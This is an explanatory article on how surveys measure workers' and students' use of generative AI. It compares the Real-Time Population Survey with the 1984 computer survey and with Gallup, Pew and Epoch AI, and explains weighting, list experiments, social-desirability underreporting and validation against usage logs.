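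Some of the missing use is probably informal. Bonney and colleagues found firms whose workers used AI for tasks although the firm had not adopted it in any business function, and others that had adopted it but whose workers did not use it for tasks. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent named writing or editing as one of the tasks.

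Few firms reported that AI had changed their number of employees. Tabarrok reports that AI had raised employment according to 2.8 percent of answers in the 2023–24 supplement, and reduced it according to 2.6 percent. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, the shares were 2.3 and 2.0 percent. A manager can easily overlook a tool that employees use for a few emails and that doesn't affect staffing, but an employee answering a survey about AI may well count those emails as using AI for work.

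## A worker survey modelled on the 1980s computer question

The figure of about 41 percent of workers comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), whose main AI question is copied from the one behind Krueger's study. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) needed similar questions about generative AI, the personal computer and the internet to compare the three, so they took the wording of the Census Bureau's computer supplement and replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI".

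### The copied question

About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 fill in the RPS online each quarter, and roughly 3,500 of them have jobs. The survey's questions about work and pay come from the Current Population Survey, often word for word and in the same order.

The AI part of the survey defines generative AI as artificial intelligence that "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts" and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Bick and colleagues included the names because some people know a product without knowing the term. Employed respondents then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, later, a similar question about use outside the job.

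The AI survey does not copy the 1984 computer survey exactly. The Census Bureau dropped the word "directly" from its computer question in 2001, and Bick and colleagues followed the later version, so a manager whose assistant drafts letters with ChatGPT could arguably say yes. In 1984 a relative could also answer for a worker, and may not have known about occasional use. Both differences probably make AI use look slightly more common, relative to computer use in 1984, than it is.

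FRED publishes the survey's results for work and, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), its results for use of any kind.

| Wave | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Adults aged 18–64 who use it for any purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 46.3% |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 51.9% |
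| August 2025 | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 55.9% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 61.8% |

With 3,500 workers, a single result can be off by 1.5 percentage points or more by chance, so the dip in late 2024 probably doesn't mean that use fell. Daily use is much rarer. In November 2025, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI on every workday of the previous week, up from 9 percent a year earlier.

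### People who said they had never heard of it

The 2024 figures in the table differ from those Bick and colleagues first published. Until August 2025, respondents first had to say whether they had heard of generative AI. Those who said no skipped the remaining AI questions and counted as non-users.

In August 2025 Bick and colleagues tested this order in a randomised experiment, described in the online appendix to the published article. In the group that got the old order, 79.6 percent said they had heard of generative AI. The other group first answered whether they used it, and non-users could then give "had not heard of it" as a reason. In that group, 88.4 percent had heard of it. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people claimed ignorance because they guessed it would spare them further questions. Panel members receive between $1.65 and $2.75 per completed survey, so they have little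 reason to prolong one.

The trend supports this suspicion. Under the old sequence, the share who had heard of generative AI was 79.4 percent in August 2024 and almost the same a year later, although use of any kind rose by ten points over that year. An accurate measure of awareness should have risen too.

Bick and colleagues therefore gave more weight to users in the 2024 data, which raised the rates by five to six points. For work, the average of the two 2024 waves rose from 26.5 to about 32 percent. The experiment explains only part of this increase. Among people who had heard of the technology, use was similar in both groups, so the extra awareness alone would raise 26.5 percent only to about 29.4. The rest must come from remaining differences between the groups or from other changes in how Bick and colleagues processed the data. The correction affects growth measured from 2024 but not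 growth since August 2025.

### Faster than the personal computer?

In a February 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues compared the 27 percent of workers who used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release with the 25 percent who used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release. They concluded that AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the computer. The published version, which uses the corrected rates, concludes that AI has spread faster.

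AI's lead over computers grew in later waves of the survey. In November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI. The figure for computers was 37.4 percent in 1989, eight years after the release of the IBM PC.

The starting dates are debatable, and Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. But other choices would make AI adoption look even faster compared with computer adoption. The Apple II and two other popular machines went on sale in 1977, and starting from then would add four years to the computer's rise. The 1984 question also counted minicomputers and mainframes, which were older still.

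The comparison is weaker on what a "yes" means. Like the computer question, the AI question specifies no period or frequency. Follow-up questions show how much this matters for AI. Of the 31.0 percent of workers who said yes in November 2024, this is how often they had used it in the previous week:

| Use for work in the previous week | Share of all workers |
|---|---|
| Every workday | 9.1% |
| Several days, but not every workday | 9.6% |
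| One day | 7.7% |
| Not at all | 4.6% |

Two in five of those who said yes had used generative AI on at most one day. On the days they used it, a fifth of users spent less than 15 minutes on it, and 8 percent spent four hours or more.

Nobody has equivalent figures for 1984. But an employer had to buy an office computer, usually for a particular job, whereas anyone with a web browser can try a chatbot for free in a minute. Many early computer users were secretaries and other administrative staff, and a secretary with a word processor probably used it every day. If at least half of the computer users of 1984 used one every workday, daily use of computers was at least as common then as daily use of AI was in November 2025, when the technology was the same age.

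More workers had tried generative AI after three years than had tried computers, but it is uncertain whether more relied on AI than had relied on computers. Bick and colleagues warned that similar adoption rates need not mean similar benefits, since AI costs much less to adopt.

Generative AI's lead over the computer is largest outside work, where the comparison is also least exact. In the 2025 revision, 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, against 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. Bick and colleagues dropped the words "at home" from their question because people use chatbots on their phones anywhere. Counting this private use as well as use at work, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that generative AI reached nearly 40 percent adoption in two years, while the internet took about five years and the personal computer about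 twelve. Neither internet data series separates use at work from private use, so neither shows how fast the internet reached offices.

The same kinds of workers took up both technologies first. About 40 percent of college graduates and 20 percent of other workers used computers in 1984, and the shares using generative AI in 2024 were about the same. In both years, users earned more than non-users. The main exception is sex, since women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to use computers, while men were 7.5 points more likely than women to use generative AI. A pay gap between AI users and non-users would therefore be open to the same objection as Krueger's premium.

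### An online panel with weights

The Census Bureau draws its households at random. The RPS uses Qualtrics, a commercial survey company with about 15 million panel members who signed up online. Qualtrics invites members by quota, so the sample has roughly the right mix of sex, age, race, education, marital status, income and region. It removes people who answer in less than half the typical time or who won't promise to give their best answers.

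Bick and colleagues then correct the remaining differences with weights. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the 2024 waves, graduates made up 45.4 percent of employed respondents but 42.0 percent of American workers, so weighting on education alone would give each graduate a weight of 42.0 / 45.4 = 0.93 and each non-graduate 58.0 / 54.6 = 1.06. To match many characteristics at once, they use raking, which adjusts the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. Their scheme covers 295 categories, including occupations.

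Weighting removes only the bias that comes from having the wrong mix of groups. In the example below, the sample shares are real and the panel's rates of AI use are close to the real ones for 2024. The last column is invented and assumes that people who join online panels use AI more than others with the same education.

| | Share of sample | Share of workers | AI use in the panel | AI use among all such workers |
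|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 45.4% | 42.0% | 40% | 35% |
| Non-graduates | 54.6% | 58.0% | 20% | 16% |

The true rate is 24.0 percent, but the unweighted estimate is 29.1 percent and the weighted estimate is 28.4 percent. Weighting removes 0.7 points of the error and leaves 4.4, because it still uses graduates who joined the panel to represent those who did not.

There is some evidence of such a bias in the real data. Computing, mathematics and statistics is the college subject most over-represented among the RPS's graduates compared with official figures. The weights, which do not include college subject, barely improve the match. Personal habits also seem to matter a great deal for AI use. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey's economists, reports that some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and that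 age, education and sex explain little of the difference. If those habits also make someone more likely to join an online panel, weighting by age, education, sex and occupation won't remove the bias.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that their respondents could differ from other Americans in ways they cannot observe. They respond that the RPS matches government surveys on hours, earnings, job tenure and working from home. That is reassuring about the panel in general, but respondents with typical hours and pay could still be unusually keen on new software.

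In December 2024, 27.1 percent of workers in another survey that included the same questions said they used generative AI, compared with 26.5 percent in the RPS before the correction. But the other survey also used an online panel, so the results could be close because both panels have the same bias.

### Panels recruited at random

Some organisations recruit panel members at random, often by drawing postal addresses, instead of letting people sign up. The panel is therefore not made up of people who went looking for online surveys, though refusals can still distort it.

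In February 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed a sample of this kind that included people without internet access. Bick and colleagues report that 27 percent of adults under 65 in Pew's survey had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent in the RPS six to nine months later. After the correction for awareness, the RPS figure for all its respondents is 32 percent. Growth in use between the two surveys could explain the gap, but Pew's question about ever having used ChatGPT should have caught more people than the RPS question about current use. The comparison rules out a very large bias, but not one of a few points.

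Surveys of AI use at work agree less well. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found that estimates from worker surveys ranged from 20 to 40 percent, partly because the surveys measured use differently. Gallup asks members of its randomly recruited panel "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role" and offers seven answers, from "daily" to "never" (eMarketer, *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025*, 2025). It counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year as a user. By that definition, 50 percent of employees were users in February 2026 (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026), compared with 43.4 percent in the RPS that month.

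The two surveys give nearly the same figure for daily use. Allen compared the 12 percent in the November 2025 RPS with 8 percent in a Gallup survey from the middle of that year, but Gallup's autumn figure was also 12 percent, as the news site KSL reported. If people in the RPS's online panel were much keener on AI, the RPS should have found more daily users than Gallup did. The match doesn't prove that they weren't, because the RPS counts only generative AI and requires use on every workday of one particular week, which should make its figure lower than Gallup's.

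Pew reported in October 2025 that roughly one in five American workers used AI on the job, less than half the share Gallup found that autumn when it counted any use. Both organisations recruit at random, so recruitment is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The wording of the questions is a more likely cause.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling company Ipsos also use a panel recruited through postal addresses. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that half of the 2,021 adults surveyed in March 2026 had used AI in the past week. In February, 57.9 percent of RPS respondents reported using generative AI for any purpose, but the question did not specify a period. If the share of users who had not used it in the previous week was the same as in November 2024, about 48 percent of RPS respondents had used it within a week. Unlike the RPS, the Epoch AI survey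 includes people over 64 and asked about all AI, but on this measure the RPS's online panel does not seem to overstate use.

The RPS panel may overstate AI use for particular tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July and found that 46 percent of those who analysed data at work used AI for it. In the RPS, the rate for analysing data to identify trends was 57.5 percent, even though its interviews were earlier and its question asked about regular use. For reading work documents, the rates were 39 percent in the Epoch AI survey and 61.3 percent in the RPS, where the task was reading documents to gather technical information. But RPS respondents see only the ten tasks that matter most in their occupation, and people may well use AI more for their central tasks, so the difference could come from the choice of tasks or from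 the panel.

### What moves the figure

Much of the disagreement between the rates comes from differences in how they are defined. The rows on reference period, denominator and purpose compare answers from the same survey wave, and the row on products combines the two 2024 waves. The figure for use in the previous week is from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| What changes | Narrower version | Broader version |
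|---|---|---|
| Reference period (RPS, May 2026) | Used for work last week: 39.2% | Use for work, no period: 45.2% |
| Term (RPS and Gallup, February 2026) | "Generative AI": 43.4% | "Artificial intelligence": 50% |
| Product (RPS, late 2024, any purpose) | ChatGPT: 32% | Any generative AI: 45% |
| Denominator (RPS, November 2025, daily users) | Of all workers: 12% | Of workers who use it for work: 29% |
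| Purpose and population (RPS, May 2026) | Workers, for their job: 45.2% | All adults aged 18–64, any purpose: 61.8% |

The RPS and Gallup questions differ in their answer options as well as their terms, so the 6.6-point difference is not purely the effect of leaving out "generative". The denominator row is the easiest to misread in a headline, since "Twelve percent of workers use AI every day" and "29 percent of AI users use it every day" describe the same people.

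Epoch AI found in March 2026 that half of employed users used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. That figure leaves out workers who had not used AI that week. If employed people used AI at the same rate as other adults, about half of them had used it that week, and only about a quarter of all workers used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks.

### AI inside ordinary software

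Every rate above also depends on respondents knowing that they used AI, and they may not realize it when a spreadsheet suggests a formula or an email program drafts a reply.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, set up a group of statisticians and policymakers to advise on measuring AI use. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) concludes that statistical offices should ask people only about conscious use, in which they know they are using AI. The group also advised against broad questions such as "Have you used AI?", because people are unsure what counts. It recommended asking about particular activities, such as getting information from a chatbot or generating an image, or about use in areas of life such as work or education.

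Respondents recognise activities more easily than areas of life, but a list of activities needs frequent updates as the technology changes, and each update makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Areas of life stay the same, but people may not connect a tool with an area unless the question gives examples. The group recommended testing how respondents understand both kinds of question before choosing between them.

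For now, statistical offices word the question differently. Austria's asks whether people have ever used tools that generate content, Eurostat asks about the last three months, and Britain's Office for National Statistics asks how much people have "chosen to use" AI in the past month. The British wording comes closest to asking about conscious use, but a worker whose employer requires a tool might reasonably report none.

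The RPS follows part of this advice. It asks specifically about use on the job, gives examples of products, and since August 2025 has included a list of tasks. Its list of products includes generative AI built into other software, such as Microsoft Copilot, which 16 percent of adults said they used in late 2024. But only people who have already said they use generative AI see that list. In the firm surveys, lists of technologies may have reminded respondents of tools they had forgotten. In the RPS, a worker who drafts emails with a built-in assistant but doesn't think of it as generative AI would answer no before seeing the list.

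## Students who report less AI use than they ascribe to their peers

Some people use AI without noticing, while others know they use it but would rather not say so. Most research on this second group concerns students, whose teachers may punish them for using it.

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) reports a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in the winter of 2024–25. Imas had noticed that published rates of AI use ranged from about 40 to 80 percent, and suspected that some people were ashamed to admit using it. The researchers therefore asked students about other people's AI use as well as their own, a method called indirect questioning, because someone who won't admit to a habit may be willing to say that their friends have it.

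About 60 percent of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas added that students most often reported using AI zero to one day a week, while their median answer for peers was four to five days.

The researchers then showed the two percentages to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain the difference. These students mostly pointed to shame and fear of seeming incompetent. The Hechinger Report quotes students who said that admitting to AI use was like admitting you are "lazy" or "not able to complete coursework independently". Another thought students feared expulsion. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias is a key reason surveys underestimate AI use in education, and Imas put the true share much closer to 90 percent than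 to 60.

### Why the two answers should match

Suppose 700 of a university's 1,000 students use AI. If everyone answers honestly, 70 percent say they use it. Their guesses about how many of their peers use it also average 70 percent, as long as the guesses that are too high balance those that are too low. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, both answers estimate the same number because all the respondents belong to the group they are describing. With 338 respondents, chance could move a result of 60 percent by about 5 points, but not by 30.

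The argument works if students estimate a percentage, but not if they answer yes or no about a typical student. When 70 percent of students use AI, the typical student uses it, so 100 percent of honest and well-informed respondents would say yes. Descriptions of the Chicago question differ on this point. Imas said that students had to think of "a representative friend", while The Hechinger Report writes that 90 percent of them believed the average student used AI. If they answered yes or no about a typical student, a 90 percent result is compatible with a true rate of 60 percent.

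The answers about days per week avoid this problem, but Imas compared a median with a most common answer, and these can differ even for the same set of honest answers. If 40 percent of students never use AI, "zero to one day" may well be the most common answer even if many of the others use it daily.

### Shame or a wrong guess

Even if the students did estimate a percentage, the 30-point gap may arise because some users deny using AI, because students overestimate how many others use it, or both. Each row of this table would produce the Chicago figures, assuming that only AI users report using it.

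| True share of users | Users who admit it | Average guess about peers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | All of them | 30 points too high |
| 75% | 80% | 15 points too high |
| 90% | 67% | Correct |

The survey provides two numbers for three unknowns, so nobody can tell from these answers alone which row is closest to the truth.

The first row has a good precedent. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that students could also overestimate their peers' AI use, because they hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops.

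They still favour shame as the explanation, partly because of the follow-up survey. But the 98 students in that survey were explaining other people's answers, and they knew no more about actual use than the first group did. A student who overestimates how many people use AI will naturally conclude that many of those who say no are hiding it. One respondent gave the opposite explanation, that a small group of heavy users leads everyone else to assume most students rely on AI.

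Imas also says he sees ChatGPT on students' screens when he walks through his own classes. This is weak evidence, because seeing those screens may also mislead students about how much their peers use AI. As he said himself, he can see who has ChatGPT open but not what they use it for.

Interviews confirm that students feel ashamed. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports on 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight of them told close friends or people who already used AI openly. This supports the claim that students have a motive to keep quiet, but it does not fit neatly with the 90 percent. If students hide their AI use from one another, they should underestimate how much their classmates use it, unless they assume that everyone else is like them.

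The gap does not appear everywhere. At a liberal arts college, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students thought 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, while 62.0 percent said they used it at least occasionally during the semester. The two questions differ, and students might have given a higher estimate if the question about peers had included occasional use. Even so, the 2.5-point difference suggests that students asked to estimate a percentage do not always hide much of their own use or greatly overestimate their peers' use. The small gap does not prove that students reported their own use honestly, because those who judge how common AI use is by what others admit would underestimate it too.

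If shame causes the gap, the gap should be larger among people who feel more shame. Oré Gálvez, Choque Pomasunco and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI Use Gap* by comparing how much 150 students in the Peruvian Andes reported using AI with how much use they said they declared. Students reported more use than they said they declared, but the difference had no clear link to how much stigma they perceived. The test was weak because the three survey questions about stigma agreed so poorly with one another that it could easily have missed a real link.

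### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answer to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have a younger sister". The second group sees the same four and a fifth, "I use AI for my coursework". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so nobody can tell which three apply to a person who answers "3".

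Because chance decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. The difference between the average counts therefore estimates how many people the fifth statement applies to. These are invented results for 1,000 people in each group:

| Number of true statements | Four statements | Five statements, including AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 250 | 190 |
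| 2 | 350 | 310 |
| 3 | 250 | 290 |
| 4 | 50 | 130 |
| 5 | – | 20 |
| Average | 1.90 | 2.30 |

The difference of 0.40 means that an estimated 40 percent of students use AI. If only 25 percent of a separate group said yes when asked directly, more than a third of users would be hiding their use.

The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement does not change how they answer the others. The 20 people who answered 5 revealed that they use AI. If they had answered 4 to hide this, the estimate would have fallen to 38 percent. Researchers therefore try to include one harmless statement that almost everyone will reject and another that almost everyone will accept.

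The main drawback is lower precision. In this example, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 50 percent. If the same 2,000 people had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 1.1 points.

List experiments do not always improve on direct questions. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, reviewed studies that compared survey answers with the truth about each respondent, and found that the format sometimes confuses people or makes the topic seem more sensitive. They distinguish three reasons for misreporting: fear of punishment, worry about what others think, and a wish to think well of oneself. Hiding a person's answer helps with the first two but does little for a student who won't admit to themselves how much they rely on AI. Imas gave this as a reason for asking about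 peers instead.

### Students who hide cheating

In May 2023, Nguyen and Goto ran an early list experiment on AI with 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, 2024). Four of the statements were harmless, such as having served on the class management board or planning to take summer courses. The fifth was that the student had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT.

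The average count was 1.821 with four statements and 2.058 with five, which implies that an estimated 23.7 percent had cheated. When the researchers directly asked the group that had seen four statements, 9.6 percent admitted to cheating. The gap of 14 points has a standard error of 7, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 28 points.

Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimated that about 33 percent of women in their later years of study had cheated, 43 points more than among newly enrolled women. That implies a rate of minus 10 percent for the new students, which is impossible and shows how noisy the method becomes when researchers divide the sample.

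Another group's list included a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. The list method put the share at 21.6 percent, and 22.5 percent admitted the intention when asked directly. Students apparently felt free to admit that they planned to cheat but not that they had cheated. Fear of punishment explains this pattern better than shame does, because the university could fail students in a course for cheating and expel repeat offenders, but its rules did not cover plans.

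Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, repeated the experiment with British students in August 2024 and got similar figures. When asked directly, 8.9 percent said they had used AI to cheat in the past 12 months, while the list estimate was 21.9 percent (standard error 6.5 points).

But the direct question also let students answer that they had used the tools and did not know whether this was cheating, and 9.4 percent chose that answer. Adding them to those who said yes gives 18.3 percent, close to the list estimate. In the list, an unsure student had to count the statement as either true or false, so much of the apparent concealment could be uncertainty about the rules. When the students described what they had done, some who had asked ChatGPT for an essay plan called it cheating and others did not.

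A larger survey had the same difficulty. In 2024, Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues used an indirect method to survey more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities. They found that at least 9 percent of those who used AI had cheated with it. In an interview for the university, Chirikov told Kapoor that the figure was conservative because students had to recognise that their use broke the rules.

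These results concern cheating, whereas most surveys ask about use. When asked directly, 81.4 percent of the British students said they had used at least one generative AI tool in the past 12 months, compared with 60 percent at Chicago a few months later. Different students and different wording may explain the gap, but direct questions evidently do not always produce low rates.

### Paid survey-takers

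A list experiment with adults comes closer to the surveys of workers. Prolific is a platform that pays people to take part in research, and some studies on it forbid AI. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 504 of its members directly in July 2026 whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there, and 11.3 percent said yes. Another 1,996 members answered two lists each, which reduces the noise, and the estimate from the lists was 14.2 percent. The 3-point difference could easily be chance.

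This result suggests little deliberate concealment, but both figures may be too low. Of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories, 68.4 percent had used it on a study at least once. They had done so in only 1 percent of their submissions, so many of those who said no may have forgotten. A list experiment does not correct for forgetting, because it only hides each person's answer.

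Answers also differ between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ended a 2025 survey by asking participants whether they had used AI to fill it in, and assured them that the answer would not affect their pay. All 150 participants on Prolific said no, although copying and pasting suggested that a few had used it. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar marketplace, 38.8 percent said yes.

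### Hiding and exaggerating at work

Employees may have reasons to overstate or understate their AI use. Imas pointed out that where an employer encourages AI, people who avoid it may overstate their own use. In an indirect survey, they would then report more use for themselves than for their colleagues, the reverse of the gap among students.

The best evidence that workers care who sees them use AI comes from a field experiment on an online labour platform. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) randomised whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on AI recommendations in short data-labelling jobs. When evaluators could see this, workers relied on AI less and performed worse. They feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

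The experimenter varied only what the evaluators could see, so the difference in behaviour must come from the workers' concern about their image. The experiment measured actual rather than reported use, and these workers did use AI less, so a survey that recorded less use would have been correct. Workers who have the same concern but can use AI unseen are likely to conceal it, though the experiment did not test this.

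Pressure to use AI more can also change what people do. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped at or just above the target, and 31 percent of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, total queries fell by 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop, and the change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero.

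An employee who sent empty queries to reach the target could truthfully tell a survey that they used AI for their job, and might even count as a daily user. Neither anonymity nor a list experiment would correct this, because the employee's answer is true. Employees at a company without such a target have less reason to send empty queries, so the finding shows how large the distortion can be under a strict rule, not how common it is.

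Polls by software companies suggest that many workers also exaggerate when they talk about their AI use or skill. PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, describes a poll involving the analytics company Visier in which 48 percent of 1,000 full-time American employees admitted to overstating how much they used AI or how well they understood it. The question combines use and understanding, and only overstated use would affect an adoption rate.

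WalkMe, which sells software meant to help employees use AI, commissioned a poll of 2,037 American workers that asked about both overstating their knowledge of AI and hiding their use of it. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.3 percent admitted to having pretended to know AI in a meeting, down from 45.2 percent a year earlier. The share who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 to 32.5 percent.

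Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that firms handle AI badly, and the polls rely on people to report their own dishonesty accurately. The polls also cover how workers behave in front of managers and colleagues, and someone who exaggerates in a meeting may have no reason to do so in an anonymous questionnaire. The polls make it plausible that exaggeration and concealment are both common, but they give no basis for adjusting a survey's adoption rate.

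The evidence is weaker for executives. German executives reported far more AI use by their firms than the official survey found, but pressure to look modern is only one of several possible reasons.

### The direction of the bias

When researchers can check answers against the truth, they find that people misreport in the direction they think others approve of. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people who have done something disreputable often deny it, while few others falsely confess. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85 percent of tax evaders denied evading tax. For admired behaviour such as voting, most errors come from people who falsely say they did it.

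This suggests that students underreport their AI use, though the evidence is better for cheating than for ordinary use. The true rate at Chicago was probably above 60 percent, but the study does not show by how much.

Workers may underreport AI use in offices that frown on it and overreport it in offices that admire it. These errors may partly cancel in a national average, but they would not in a comparison between a firm that discourages AI and one that rewards it. Imas expects the shame about AI to fade, which would reduce underreporting and so change the net error over time.

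A list experiment among employees could show which error is larger. But with the precision of the invented example, distinguishing a five-point bias from chance would take at least 8,000 respondents, more than twice the number of workers in a round of the Real-Time Population Survey.

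## Checking what people say against usage logs

A list experiment can spare people embarrassment, but it can't correct answers from people who have forgotten. To check an answer, researchers need a usage log, a record of use that the software keeps. In a validation study, researchers compare each person's survey answers with the log that person supplies.

Researchers get logs by installing tracking software on people's phones or computers, obtaining records from an employer, or asking people to export and share their own chat history (data donation).

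### Three measures of error

Suppose logs show that five workers use AI for 10 to 50 minutes a day, and two surveys ask them how long they use it.

| | Logged minutes a day | Answer in survey A | Answer in survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Worker 2 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Worker 3 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Worker 4 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Worker 5 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 72 | 30 |
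| Correlation with the log | | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Workers at 30 minutes or more | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Workers on the correct side of 30 minutes | | 3 | 3 |

The correlation measures how closely the answers follow the logs, on a scale from −1 to 1. In survey A it is almost perfect, because workers who use AI more also report more. But their average answer is 72 minutes, which is 2.4 times their logged average. The correlation does not measure this overstatement, because it would stay the same if everyone doubled their answer.

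In survey B the answers have nothing to do with the logs, yet the average is exactly right because the errors cancel out.

Researchers can also count how many people the survey puts in the right category. If a "user" is someone who spends at least 30 minutes a day on AI, both surveys classify three of the five workers correctly. Survey A gives an adoption rate of 100 percent, while survey B gives the true rate of 60 percent. An adoption rate can therefore be right even when many answers are wrong. Those wrong answers can still distort a comparison of users' and non-users' pay, because it depends on which workers are counted as users.

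A study of 45 people found something close to survey A. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.87, but reported use averaged 73 minutes and logged use averaged 4. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) includes this study in its review of such comparisons for phones, social media and other digital media.

### Phones, the internet and social media

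Researchers checked people's answers against usage logs for older technologies long before they did so for AI. Jürgens, Stark and Magin (2019) describe a 2013 study in which Boase and Ling compared answers about calls and text messages with mobile operators' records. Some people overstated their use and others understated it. In 2016, Scharkow compared answers about internet use with logs from software that recorded what a large sample of German households did online. People tended to overstate their use, and the correlation between answers and logs ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 depending on the activity. Answers about specific activities, such as visiting social networks, seemed more accurate than answers about internet use in general, which supports the advice to ask about specific uses of AI.

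Parry and colleagues searched for every study that compared people's answers with usage logs. They kept 47 of 12,132 search results, which yielded 106 separate estimates of how answers relate to logs. Of these, 66 compared the amount of use people reported with the amount in the logs. Their average correlation was 0.38, which means that differences in people's answers account for only about 14 percent (0.38 squared) of the differences in their logged use. The other 40 estimates concerned questionnaires about problematic use, such as phone addiction, and their average correlation was 0.25.

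In 49 comparisons from Parry and colleagues, average reported use was within 5 percent of average logged use only three times. People overstated their use in 23 comparisons and understated it in the other 23. The combined estimate is a 21 percent overstatement, with a margin of error from a 6 percent understatement to a 54 percent overstatement. The studies differed far more than chance would explain, and neither the type of question nor the logging method clearly explained the differences. Researchers therefore can't take a correction factor from research on phones and apply it to AI.

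### Random errors and errors tied to use

Random errors make survey results less precise and tend to shrink measured pay gaps. Errors that depend on how much people use a technology distort results in other ways. For example, if light users overstate their use and heavy users understate it, use will look more evenly spread in the survey than it is.

Scharkow found that reporting errors were systematic rather than random, and mostly overstatements. Parry and colleagues considered it an open question whether the errors are systematic or random, but noted that more studies point to systematic ones. In several of those studies, accuracy depended on how much the person used the technology, and in one it depended on the person's well-being.

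Some of this dependence comes from the answer options. In Scharkow's data, people who were online more than 15 hours a week could not overstate their use, because they were already in the highest category, and people who were hardly ever online could not understate it. With a yes-or-no question, users can only understate their use and non-users can only overstate it, so the direction of every error depends on actual use.

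Parry and colleagues give a reason for poor recall that also applies to AI. People find it hard to remember things they do often, in short bursts and in the middle of other activities. A worker who asks a chatbot a quick question twenty times a day would have the same difficulty. But whether someone uses AI at all should be easier to remember than how many minutes they spend on it, so adoption rates are probably more accurate than reported hours.

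### Donated chat histories

A donated chat history shows what people asked for as well as how often they asked. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used such histories in *LLMs as Oracles* to study how people bring subjective personal questions to chatbots. They distinguished eight roles a user can give the chatbot. In four, the user hands over the judgement, for instance by asking the chatbot to choose a course of action, and in the other four the user asks for help reaching one, for instance by asking for a list of options.

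Fifty-two Americans ranked the eight roles by how often they used them. They then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, and an AI model sorted their 140,834 messages. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

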